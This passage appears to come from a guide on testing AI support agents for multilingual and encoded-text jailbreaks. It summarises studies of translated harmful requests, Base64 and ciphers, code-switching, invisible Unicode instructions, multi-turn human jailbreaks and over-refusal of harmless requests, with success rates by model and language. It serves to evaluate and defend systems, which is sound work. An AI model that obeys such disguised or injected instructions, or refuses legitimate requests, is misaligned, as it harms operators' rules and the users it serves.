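Replies are also hard to score when a model begins by refusing and then gives the help anyway. Maple and colleagues use two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much it helps someone carry it out. They give both scores in most categories, so an answer that condemns the act and then explains how to do it can still get a 2 for help. The refund equivalent is an agent that apologises because the 30 days are up, then pays the money back "as a gesture of goodwill".

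A reply that looks garbled may be in code, especially if the customer wrote in code. Maple and colleagues make a reasonable effort to decode such replies before scoring them, because the customer could do the same.

### Promises and payments

If the agent answers, "Your refund is on its way," but never uses the refund tool, the attack still counts as successful under some definitions. Maple and colleagues found that published studies differ on whether success means that the model didn't explicitly refuse, made a real attempt to answer, or fully delivered what the attacker wanted. They give this difference as one reason they couldn't always reproduce the success rates in earlier papers.

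For an agent with tools, the clearest measure is whether it completes the action the attacker wanted. In one test from *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, the attacker wants the agent to post the user's personal information in a public review. The attack fails if the agent mentions the user's address only to the user, or if it buys the product but doesn't post the information. When the agent wrongly claims that it can't find the product, the scorers record a failed attack and mark the broken task separately, so that the malfunction isn't mistaken for good security.

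A shop can do the same by checking its payment records after every run. This check also finds the opposite error, in which the agent tells the customer no but has already sent the money. Promises are still worth counting separately, because a customer who has one in writing will complain when no money arrives, and the shop may decide to pay.

A test that gives the agent tools has to run until the agent has either acted or clearly declined. Zhang's customer-service benchmark scores only the agent's first reply, but a real agent may use that reply to ask for the order number and then pay the refund two messages later.

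### When a model is the judge

Reading thousands of replies takes people a long time, so testers usually use a judge model instead. In *IndicSafeEval*, the judge gets the policy text, the user's request and the reply, and scores the reply on a five-point scale. A judge for refund tests also needs the shop's policy, because the sentence "I have refunded your lamp" doesn't show on its own that the reply breaks a rule.

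Judges can misread the languages under test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used a model as judge in multilingual or low-resource work. Only one combined the verdicts of several judges. The survey concludes that researchers trust such judges too much and that evaluations often overestimate performance in low-resource languages.

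Two capable judges can disagree about what counts as garbled. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 71 of the Swahili Llama replies described above as invalid, while GPT-4o marked 94. The same study compared GPT-4o with people on 300 replies from other models. The people marked 136 of them unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. These similar totals don't show how often the people and GPT-4o agreed about the same reply, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

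*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) describes a better check. Native speakers labeled 100 replies in each language, and the researchers calculated agreement separately for each one. Scores ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In early trials, GPT-4o also judged replies more accurately in the original language than in English translation, so translating replies for the judge may add errors.

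A judge that is slightly less accurate in one language can create a false difference between languages. Suppose an agent pays forbidden refunds in 4% of runs in both English and Swahili. If the judge makes no errors in English but mistakes 5% of the Swahili refusals for approvals, the Swahili rate will appear to be about 9%. Maple and colleagues found that judges do tend to make this kind of mistake, labeling safe replies unsafe. Using payment records for the main result avoids the problem, and the judge then only has to sort the runs in which no money moved.

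### A worked example

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message can get a refund in one run and a refusal in the next. Damianakis and Psounis therefore treat an attack's success as a probability. For an injected text *x*, it is

*ρ*(*x*) = Pr[*J*(*R*, *O*) = true]

*R* is the model's reply, *O* is what the attacker wants, and *J* is the judge's decision on whether the reply achieves it by breaking the rules. A tester estimates this probability by sending the message many times. For the lamp shop, *R* should include the agent's actions as well as its words.

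Suppose the shop runs the late demand and the honest twin 100 times each in English and in Swahili. All the numbers below are invented.

| Message | Refund paid | Promised but not paid | Refused | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "[refund demand, English]", day 45 | 4 | 1 | 94 | 1 |
| "[refund demand, Swahili]", day 45 | 9 | 3 | 76 | 12 |
| "[refund request, English]", day 12 | 97 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| "[refund request, Swahili]", day 12 | 78 | 0 | 15 | 7 |

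The late demand succeeds in 4% of the English runs and 9% of the Swahili runs, a difference of 5 points. To see how much of this could be luck, the shop can calculate a 95% interval, using a method that captures the true difference in about 95 out of 100 such experiments. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with *n* runs each, a common approximation is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

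With rates of 0.04 and 0.09 and 100 runs each, the square root is about 0.035, and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.07. The interval runs from about −2 to 12 percentage points. Swahili could make the attack much more successful, make no difference or make it slightly less successful, so the shop can't yet conclude that Swahili helps an attacker.

If the shop runs each message 1,000 times and gets the same rates, with 40 refunds in English and 90 in Swahili, the interval for the difference narrows to about 3 to 7 points, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. But the extra runs only reduce the randomness in the agent's answers to these particular messages. To learn about Swahili in general, rather than one Swahili wording, the shop should spread the runs over many wordings, written or checked by Swahili speakers, and check whether one of them accounts for most of the refunds. Runs of the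 same wording tend to give similar results, so the interval for Swahili in general would be wider than the formula gives.

In 100 runs of the honest twins in each language, the agent wrongly refuses 2% of requests in English and 15% in Swahili, a difference of 13 points with an interval of about 5 to 21. The first 100 runs are therefore better evidence that the agent fails honest Swahili speakers than that Swahili helps dishonest ones. Counting garbled replies as well, 22 of the 100 honest requests in Swahili end without a refund, compared with 3 in English.

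The results suggest that the agent is generally less reliable in Swahili, since it wrongly grants and wrongly refuses refunds more often than in English. The number of extra mistakes depends on how many people write to the shop, which the test can't measure. If 20 Swahili speakers a month demand late refunds, a difference of 5 percentage points means about one extra wrongful refund. If 200 ask for refunds they are owed, the agent wrongly refuses about 30 of them, compared with 4 at the English rate.

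Blocking messages in Swahili would prevent that one extra refund but turn away all 200 honest customers. A date check in the refund tool would stop the late refunds in both languages, including the 4% in English, but it wouldn't help the honest customers. They need a model that handles Swahili better or a person who can take over the conversation. After any such change, the shop should run all four messages again, because the results apply only to the model, prompt and tools it tested.

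## Experiments that translate harmful requests

Researchers usually test how language affects safety by translating a list of harmful English requests, sending both versions to a model and comparing how often it helps. Many of the studies below use AdvBench, a list of 520 requests for things such as malware. Others use the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, a similar list that draws unsafe answers slightly more often.

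### The first results, in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put AdvBench into 12 languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labeled each one as a refusal, an on-topic answer or an unclear reply.

GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 79% of the requests in at least one of four low-resource languages, compared with under 1% in English. That comparison gives the attacker four tries at each request in the low-resource languages and only one in English. With four medium-resource languages to choose from, the attacker succeeded with 22% of the requests, and with four high-resource languages, 11%. So low-resource languages really were much weaker, but no single one came close to 79%:

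| Language | On-topic answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |

GPT-4 almost never refused requests in Hmong. The attack failed mainly because GPT-4 couldn't handle the language, and many of the unclear replies just named the language or translated the message. In one case, GPT-4 took "script" in a request for a hacking program to mean the script of a play. Even the on-topic answers tended to be less detailed than those from a well-known English jailbreak.

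In the same month, Deng, Zhang and colleagues published *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They built MultiJail, a set of more than 300 harmful requests in English and nine other languages, and used it to study accidental cases, where a person asks in their own language, and deliberate ones, where an attacker adds instructions meant to break the model's safety training. Models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, as summarized in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a later benchmark. The accidental cases also matter to companies, because a customer who writes in Bengali could get a dangerous answer without trying to trick the chatbot.

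### Single messages and whole conversations

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested translated requests on seven newer models, using Afrikaans, isiXhosa, isiZulu (the Zulu of the earlier study) and Kiswahili (Swahili). The paper came out in May 2026, but the models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024 and early 2025.

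The researchers machine-translated the MultiJail requests, translated them back into English and kept only the 47 that stayed unusually close to the original. When they sent these as single messages, fewer than 10% of answers were harmful for nearly every model and language. The two exceptions were from DeepSeek, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. With so few requests, 17.4% is only about eight harmful answers.

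Marx and Dunaiski contrast these rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili in 2023, and conclude that providers have since made translation much less effective. The real improvement may be smaller, because the 2023 figure appears to come from the deliberate test, which added jailbreak instructions to the requests, whereas Marx and Dunaiski sent the requests without them.

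They also found no statistically significant effect of language on whether a single message got a harmful answer (*p* = 0.089). If language made no difference, a spread at least this large would appear about 9% of the time. But English had the lowest rate for every model. The study rules out a gap as large as the one Yong and colleagues found in 2023, but with 47 requests it could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points.

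Attacks spread over several messages worked far better. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations from a collection of successful jailbreaks carried out by people, and sent the messages one by one. In English, the share of harmful answers ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini. These rates are high partly because every conversation had worked at least once before.

The researchers then asked native speakers to correct the first machine-translated message and continue the conversation, changing their approach in response to the model's replies. The table gives the average share of conversations that produced harmful answers.

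| Language | Fixed messages | Native speakers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 |

With fixed messages, every translated version succeeded less often than the English one. The models gave more irrelevant or garbled replies in isiXhosa and isiZulu, so the lower success rates there are weak evidence of stronger safeguards. Marx and Dunaiski argue that translation quality is the critical factor, because native speakers did better than Google Translate.

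The study's own English results count against this. People raised the rate by 15.3 points in English, where there was no translation to correct, and by less in isiXhosa and isiZulu. Much of the improvement probably came from being able to respond to the model's replies. The two columns also cover different models. The fixed messages went to all seven, but the native speakers tested only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok, which leaves out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model.

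The human test was also small, with 9 to 26 conversations per language and only one Kiswahili speaker. Individual skill mattered a great deal, as one isiZulu speaker got harmful answers 29% of the time and another 79%. The paper's conclusion gives larger gains for isiXhosa and isiZulu (28.6% and 30.6%), which are close to what the best speaker of each language achieved.

### Translation combined with another attack

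*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2025) tested six models in ten languages, with plain translated requests and with two established jailbreaks. One jailbreak rewrites the request in formal logic. The other wraps it in a long set of instructions that discourage refusal, which its inventors had tuned to work on GPT-4o. These are some of the unsafe response rates on HarmBench:

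| Model | Request | English | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | Wrapped | 15.0% | 5.0% | 82.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain | 6.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Wrapped | 0.0% | 44.0% | 13.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Plain | 6.0% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Wrapped | 94.5% | 90.5% | 72.5% | 81.0% |

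Translation alone hardly affected the two commercial models, and Sonnet 4 was as unsafe in English as in Swahili. With the wrapper added, Sonnet 4 resisted every request in English but failed on nearly half in Swahili, perhaps because it detected the wrapper in English. A company that tested only plain translations, or only English jailbreaks, would have missed this weakness.

Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, showed the opposite pattern. Translation alone produced many unsafe answers, but the wrapper worked so well in English that translating it made it less effective.

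Averaged over the models, English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe under the logic jailbreak, while Telugu went from third least safe to safest. The researchers suggest that a model has to be good at a language to follow a complicated attack in it. But they did not count invalid replies as unsafe, so Telugu may have seemed safer partly because the models failed to understand the requests.

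The study also tested two defenses. The first was a prompt that told the model to check its own answer. It cut GPT-4o's unsafe answers to wrapped Bengali requests from 82% to about 25%. But it raised unsafe answers to plain English requests from 11.5% to about 27.5% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt generally helped the more capable models most, presumably because they follow instructions better.

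The second defense was a small classifier that checks the model's reply, trained on Qwen2.5-7B's replies to plain requests. It also worked well on replies to jailbreaks, including replies from other models. On other models' replies to plain requests, one version flagged 89% of the bad replies, but 45% of the replies it flagged were fine.

### Mixed languages and changed scripts

Real customers rarely write like Google Translate. They mix languages and type in whatever alphabet is convenient. Ifebi and colleagues tested four kinds of change on 385 AdvBench requests in 18 languages, which they sorted into four tiers, from high-resource languages such as English and Spanish down to low-resource ones such as Yoruba and Guaraní:

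- **Translation** puts the whole request into the other language.
- **Code-switching** translates only the words that make the request harmful and leaves the rest in English.
- **Transliteration** translates the request and then writes it in a different script, such as Hindi in Latin letters.
- **Translationese** translates the request into the other language, back into English and then into the other language again.

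The experiments used three small open models from 2024, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. With plain translation, attacks on Llama succeeded on average about 8% of the time in the top tier of languages and over 70% in the bottom two. Llama's refusals dropped sharply between the second and third tiers. It mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and change in the second tier, but in only 31% in the third, which contains Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili.

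Transliteration had its largest effect in languages with plenty of data. On Llama, transliterated attacks succeeded 97% of the time in Chinese and 99% in both Korean and Hindi. Attacks translated into Hindi in its normal script succeeded 15% of the time.

Transliterated requests often never succeeded in languages that already use Latin letters, such as Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic. Converting these languages to Latin letters should have changed very little, yet on Qwen the success rate in Yoruba fell from 75% to 0%. A problem in the conversion or the scoring seems more likely than a real safety benefit.

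Code-switching depended less on the language. With Yoruba words, it succeeded in 82% of attempts on Llama and 62% on Aya. Most of the message stays in English, which probably makes the task easier for the model to process.

These rates are probably too high, because Ifebi and colleagues counted a reply as a success whenever their judge didn't classify it as a refusal. They discarded replies that were very short or in the wrong language, but a fluent answer about something else would still have counted.

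Some of the effect is still real. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured harmful and harmless requests separately and found that models refused fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages but kept answering harmless ones. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili mostly produced less than a tenth of the refusal signal produced by English ones.

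### Newer models

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, extended HarmBench to 60 languages and tested eight open models. Their October results differ sharply between models:

| Model | Unsafe in original English | Unsafe in translation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
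| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

Olmo had no failures in English but failed on about one in seven translated requests. Llama was less safe in English. Qwen combined low harm with few unnecessary refusals, so the two are compatible. GPT-OSS refused many requests labeled harmless, but its true rate of unnecessary refusals may be lower, because human reviewers agreed with that label for only 65% of the requests they checked.

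The English column uses the original requests, while the translated versions add details and change some of the phrasing. Some of the difference may therefore come from these changes. An average over 60 languages can also hide a few very weak ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, gives results for single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt, 5.3% of the replies gave some help with the harm. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat site, 0.5% did. Anthropic grades strictly, counting even replies that discourage drug use but include practical detail. It combines the results for all seven languages, so readers can't tell whether the model is weaker in Hindi than in English. None of the seven is a low-resource language. A company that builds a support agent on the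 model writes its own system prompt, and a prompt about products and refunds may not reduce harmful replies as much as one with safety instructions.

The biggest language effects in recent commercial models come from a test that gave them a tool for opening web pages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) sent ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help carry it out. The model first decided whether to open the page and then wrote an answer. On average, models opened the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of those in six other languages.

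| Model | Opened the page, English | Opened the page, Igbo | Harmful answer after opening, English | Harmful answer after opening, Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2% | 79.3% | 21.4% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 88.5% | 46.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.1% | 36.3% | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 64.2% | 95.9% | 40.0% | 23.5% |

Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often a request ended in a harmful answer. For Sonnet 4, this was about 11% in English and 61% in Igbo. For Gemma 4, it was about 26% in both languages. Llama 3.2-3B opened almost every page in Igbo but gave fewer harmful answers than in English. In low-resource languages, small models like this one often gave answers too poor to help anyone.

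The researchers also checked whether the models simply use tools more in other languages, by replacing the harmful requests with harmless requests for a summary. Four commercial models opened the page for about 95% of these in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, they opened it 39.1% of the time in English and 73.3% in Igbo. The models were therefore worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo.

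### Why the studies disagree

Yong and colleagues found that translating harmful requests into Zulu got past GPT-4's safeguards more than half the time, while Marx and Dunaiski found that this rarely works on later models. Better safety training would explain the change, and the results for plain requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 fit that explanation. But a model's age is only a rough guide to its safety. Olmo 3.1 is newer than GPT-4o and still has a large gap between languages. Sonnet 4 appears safe in Swahili when the request is plain, but not when it comes with a jailbreak or, in the test by Nawal and colleagues, a helpful web page.

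Scoring can change the reported success rate even more than the choice of model does. Ifebi and colleagues report a 96% success rate for AdvBench requests in Swahili on Qwen2.5-7B. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* reports 36% for the same model and language, using the full AdvBench list. The first study counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, while the second counts only replies that its judge labels unsafe, though the studies also used different translations and judges.

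The studies also handled poor translations differently. Marx and Dunaiski removed most of them before testing, which makes their single-message test cleaner but less like an attack by someone who just pastes text into Google Translate. Nawal and colleagues found that Igbo raised page-opening by 27.5 points with all the translations and by 23.3 points with only those that passed their strictest check. Mistranslation therefore explains little of that effect.

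The number of messages matters because a long conversation can defeat safeguards without translation. The same conversations succeeded at an average rate of 69% in Afrikaans and a rate of 73% in English, which shows that their success came from the method of persuasion rather than the language.

Together, the results suggest that translating a single harmful request no longer works reliably against the better commercial models. It still works on many small open models, and translation can strengthen other attacks even on the better models.

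### Refund and privacy rules

None of these experiments tested whether a model follows a company's rules. They measured only whether it helps with something harmful, so wrongly granting a refund would not count as a failure.

Privacy rules are a little closer, because providers do train models to be careful with personal information. But "What is the delivery address on this order?" is an ordinary question when it comes from the customer who placed the order, and giving anyone else the answer would be a leak. The agent needs to know who is asking, which depends on the company's login and identity checks.

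The test by Nawal and colleagues most closely resembles a support agent's work because the model has to decide whether to use a tool. If models are less selective about opening pages in Igbo, they may also be less careful about issuing refunds in Igbo. But opening a web page broke no company rule in this test, whereas issuing a late refund would break one.

The results for whole conversations suggest that a shop should first let testers argue with the agent over several messages in English, and then have fluent speakers do the same in the languages its customers use. Fixed, one-message tests in many languages take little effort, but they would have missed most of the harmful answers that people got by talking to the models in English.

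## Experiments with encoded and invisible text

For an encoded message to work as an attack, the model has to read the code and then act on what it reads. As probabilities, these two conditions are

Pr(success) = Pr(read) × Pr(act | read)

where Pr(act | read) is the chance that the model does what the message asks once it has read it. A low success rate can mean that the model reads the code and declines, or that it can't read the code at all. The difference matters to a company that plans to upgrade its support agent, because a better model may read codes that the old one couldn't.

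### The early cipher studies

Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 answered some harmful requests in Base64, which GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't read. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023), Yuan, Jiao and colleagues tried other codes on both models. Using a set-up called CipherChat, they explained a code to the model, gave it sample conversations with unsafe answers and told it to reply in the code.

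People first checked whether the replies made sense. In the Caesar cipher, a letter-shifting code, 94% of GPT-4's replies made sense and none of GPT-3.5's did. In English number codes, 100% of GPT-4's replies made sense, compared with 48% of GPT-3.5's. On requests about crime, 68.3% of GPT-4's replies in number codes were unsafe, compared with 37.2% of GPT-3.5's.

The code only partly caused the unsafe replies. When the researchers replaced the unsafe samples with safe ones, GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies fell from 68.3% to 2.0% in number codes, but only from 73.4% to 25.6% in the Caesar cipher. GPT-4 also gave 70.9% unsafe replies when the messages were in ordinary English and the prompt claimed that they were in code. Claude 2, a competitor in 2023, gave sensible replies in number codes 96% of the time, and none were unsafe.

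In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the two conditions separately on 50 requests from AdvBench. They added a sentence to each request to nudge the model toward an unsafe answer. The last column gives the results for nudged requests in plain English.

| Model | Decoded the Base64 | Harmful answers, Base64 | Harmful answers, plain |
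|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 46% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 78% | 44% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0% | 16% | 66% |

GPT-4o read every message but rarely gave a harmful answer. Base64 made Gemini much less safe but made almost no difference to the larger Llama, which already answered about half of the harmful requests when they were unencoded. The smaller Llama became safer because it couldn't read the code. Even so, 16% of its responses were judged harmful, which is odd for a model that decoded nothing. It may have understood fragments, as the researchers saw models do, or the judge model may have made mistakes.

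### How weak models fail

A model that can't decode a message often responds as if it had. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sent 300 harmful requests to five small open models, in plain English and in six altered forms. The models often said they had decoded a Base64 message and then answered a different question. Mistral 7B responded to a request for ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*, and to one about breaking into a Wi-Fi network with instructions for folding a paper airplane.

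The five models gave harmful help with 22.9% of the plain requests but with only two of the 1,500 Base64 versions. They misread 65.6% of the Base64 messages and handled 32.9% safely. Of the 343 plain requests that had produced harmful help, the models misread 299 in Base64 and responded safely to only 34. A tester who counted only harmful answers would have concluded that Base64 made the models safer. The misreading count may be somewhat too high, because the judge model applied that label more often than the person who checked its work did.

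This kind of failure is harmless when the attacker wants dangerous information. It may do more harm in a support agent with tools, which could act on a wrong guess and, for example, cancel an order.

Refusals can be misleading too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. They measured what they call the harm gap:

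gap = *r*(harmful) − *r*(harmless)

Here *r* is the share of requests the model refuses. A gap near 1 means the model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, and a gap of 0 means it refuses both at the same rate. The table shows refusals of plain requests and requests written in look-alike characters.

| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Look-alike, harmful | Look-alike, harmless |
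|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

With look-alike characters, Llama's gap fell from 0.82 to 0, while Qwen's fell only from 0.81 to 0.61, even though all four models seem about equally safe on harmful requests written this way. All four could decode at least 88% of the look-alike text, so legibility doesn't explain Llama's drop. Much of that drop came from the sentences around the request, which stated that the text was in code. When the researchers put harmless requests in ordinary English inside the same statement, Llama refused 83% of them. Qwen refused only 12%, so its drop came from the characters themselves. None of the four models could read Base64.

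More safety training improved Tülu's results on look-alike text but left them about as far behind its results on plain text. Tülu's developers published versions of the model from three stages of its training. Between the first and last, the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46 for look-alike text and from 0.55 to 0.80 for plain text.

### A workshop study of 14 models

Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues reported much higher success rates in *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, a workshop paper from October 2025. They made 40 prompts by disguising ten AdvBench requests in four ways: writing them in Base64, drawing key words as pictures made of keyboard characters, splitting the requests into pieces, and adding a meaningless string that earlier researchers had tuned to prevent refusals. Between April and June 2025, they tried the prompts on 14 models and sorted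 the replies by hand.

The average success rates were 46% for Base64, 45% for the character pictures, 52% for splitting and 38% for the meaningless strings. But the researchers counted a reply as a success if it was harmful, unclear or unrelated to the request. Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B couldn't decode Base64 and wrote about something else, which raised the Base64 success rate, whereas Maddula's study counts such replies as misreadings.

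The descriptions of individual models are more useful than the averages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decoded the Base64 and declined with a warning about the content, while o3-mini simply refused. GPT-4.1 and ChatGPT-4o gave harmful answers to some of the Base64 requests, and Grok 3 failed to block most of them. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful answers to every character picture, so some of the attacks' successes were real.

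With ten requests per disguise, one reply changes a model's rate by ten percentage points. The study reports no results for the plain requests, so it can't show how much difference the disguises made. The researchers reached some models directly and others through public chat sites, which may have extra safeguards. Despite the study's title, the attacks were jailbreaks and didn't test any company's rules.

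### Invisible instructions

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested whether models would follow instructions written in invisible characters. Each test was a trivia question with an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer, so the reply showed whether the model had followed the hidden instruction.

Graves hid text using two families of invisible characters. In the first, two kinds of zero-width character stand for the 0s and 1s that computers use to store text. The second, Unicode Tags, has an invisible counterpart for each ordinary keyboard character. Graves tested 30 questions with each family at four levels of hint, and added 30 questions with nothing hidden. Five models answered each of these 270 cases at least three times, with and without a tool for running Python, producing 8,308 outputs. The table shows how often they gave only the hidden answer.

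| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helped because a model could write a short program to decode the characters instead of working them out itself. These averages combine tests with and without hints, and the hints mattered as much as the tool. The hints told the model that the text contained a hidden instruction, and the fuller ones explained how to decode it. With no hint, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time without the tool and at most 11% with it. With the tool and a hint, the most susceptible models followed it 98–100% of the time.

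When a prompt mentions a hidden instruction and explains how to read it, following that instruction may be a reasonable interpretation of the task. Graves therefore treats the tests with hints as measuring what models can decode, and the tests without hints as measuring what they do on their own.

The providers' models differed in which invisible characters they could read. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in Tags. Opus 4 followed every instruction in Tags and 48–68% of those in zero-width characters. Graves suspects that the companies' models split text into tokens differently, but didn't check. The evidence for a difference between providers is weak. GPT-4o-mini hardly followed any hidden instructions, so the OpenAI results come mainly from one model. Haiku 4.5, unlike the other two Claude models, did slightly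 better with zero-width characters than with Tags.

Some of the hidden instructions also told the model to ignore everything it had already read. Opus 4 followed these forceful instructions less often than the neutral ones (23.9% against 32.0%), while Sonnet 4 followed them more often (59.6% against 43.7%). The comparison is uneven because the forceful instructions always came with full decoding rules and many of the neutral ones didn't. That could explain Sonnet 4's increase, and it makes Opus 4's decrease more impressive, since it occurred even with the full rules.

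A lamp shop's agent that can look up orders and pay refunds, but can't run code, most resembles the models without the tool. An agent that can run code is more exposed. When one of Maddula's altered forms used invisible characters only to pad a readable message, the small models gave harmful help 17.2% of the time, slightly less than with plain text.

### What greater ability changes

Leading models can now read Base64. In a control test for *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a study of hidden messages, a Claude model recovered 86 of 87 Base64 messages, and a GPT model and a Gemini model recovered all 87. Strong models can still read some harder codes that weaker ones can't. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 couldn't. When the researchers encoded difficult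 science questions, the models' scores depended closely on whether they had decoded the text.

Recent Claude models resist simple disguises well. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, applied six fixed disguises, including Base64, ciphers, splitting and role-play, to 7,826 harmful requests, for 46,956 attempts per model. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the reply as harmful. By that measure, 80 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Claude Fable 5 (0.04%).

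Franco gives no separate rate for Base64, but even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 had come from Base64, its success rate would be only about 1%. The true rates may be a little higher, because the judges saw only replies that an automatic scorer had already flagged. Franco also didn't test harmless encoded requests, so the models might have been refusing anything encoded, as Llama did with look-alike characters.

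Attacks that adapted to the model's replies worked much better. When another model rewrote the request after each refusal, 8.5% of the requests succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. In the successful examples Franco examined, the attacker had changed the story around the request and hadn't encoded anything.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), by contrast, reports that Base64 succeeded 75% of the time against Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, and was still the least effective of the disguises tested. The two studies used different requests and scoring, but those differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 75% and 1%.

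A more capable model is therefore more likely to read a code, but its response depends on its training. If that training covers the request, decoding helps the model recognise what it should refuse, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the workshop study. If not, the model can carry out instructions that a weaker one would have garbled. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker attributes improvements in robustness to developers' effort and investment, not to capability. Providers have put that effort into a narrow set of dangerous requests. The speaker's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

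### Decoding, obeying and breaking a rule

Decoding a message, obeying it and breaking a rule because of it are separate outcomes. The lamp shop's agent may decode an encoded refund demand without obeying it, by translating it into English and asking what the customer needs. The agent can also obey an encoded message without breaking any rule if the message asks only for the opening hours.

Some studies measure only whether a message gets past the filter. Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, reports that 76% of disguised messages succeeded against the strongest of three simulated filters, but a message counted as successful if the filter let it through, whether or not a model then obeyed it. Wang's highest figure, 97.6% for a disguise paired with an emotional appeal, comes from a formula that combines the two separate rates and adds a bonus.

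The table shows what a test of each stage would look like for the lamp shop.

| Stage | Test for the lamp shop | Study that measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the filter | The encoded message reaches the agent | Wang |
| Decoding | The agent writes out the message correctly | *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* |
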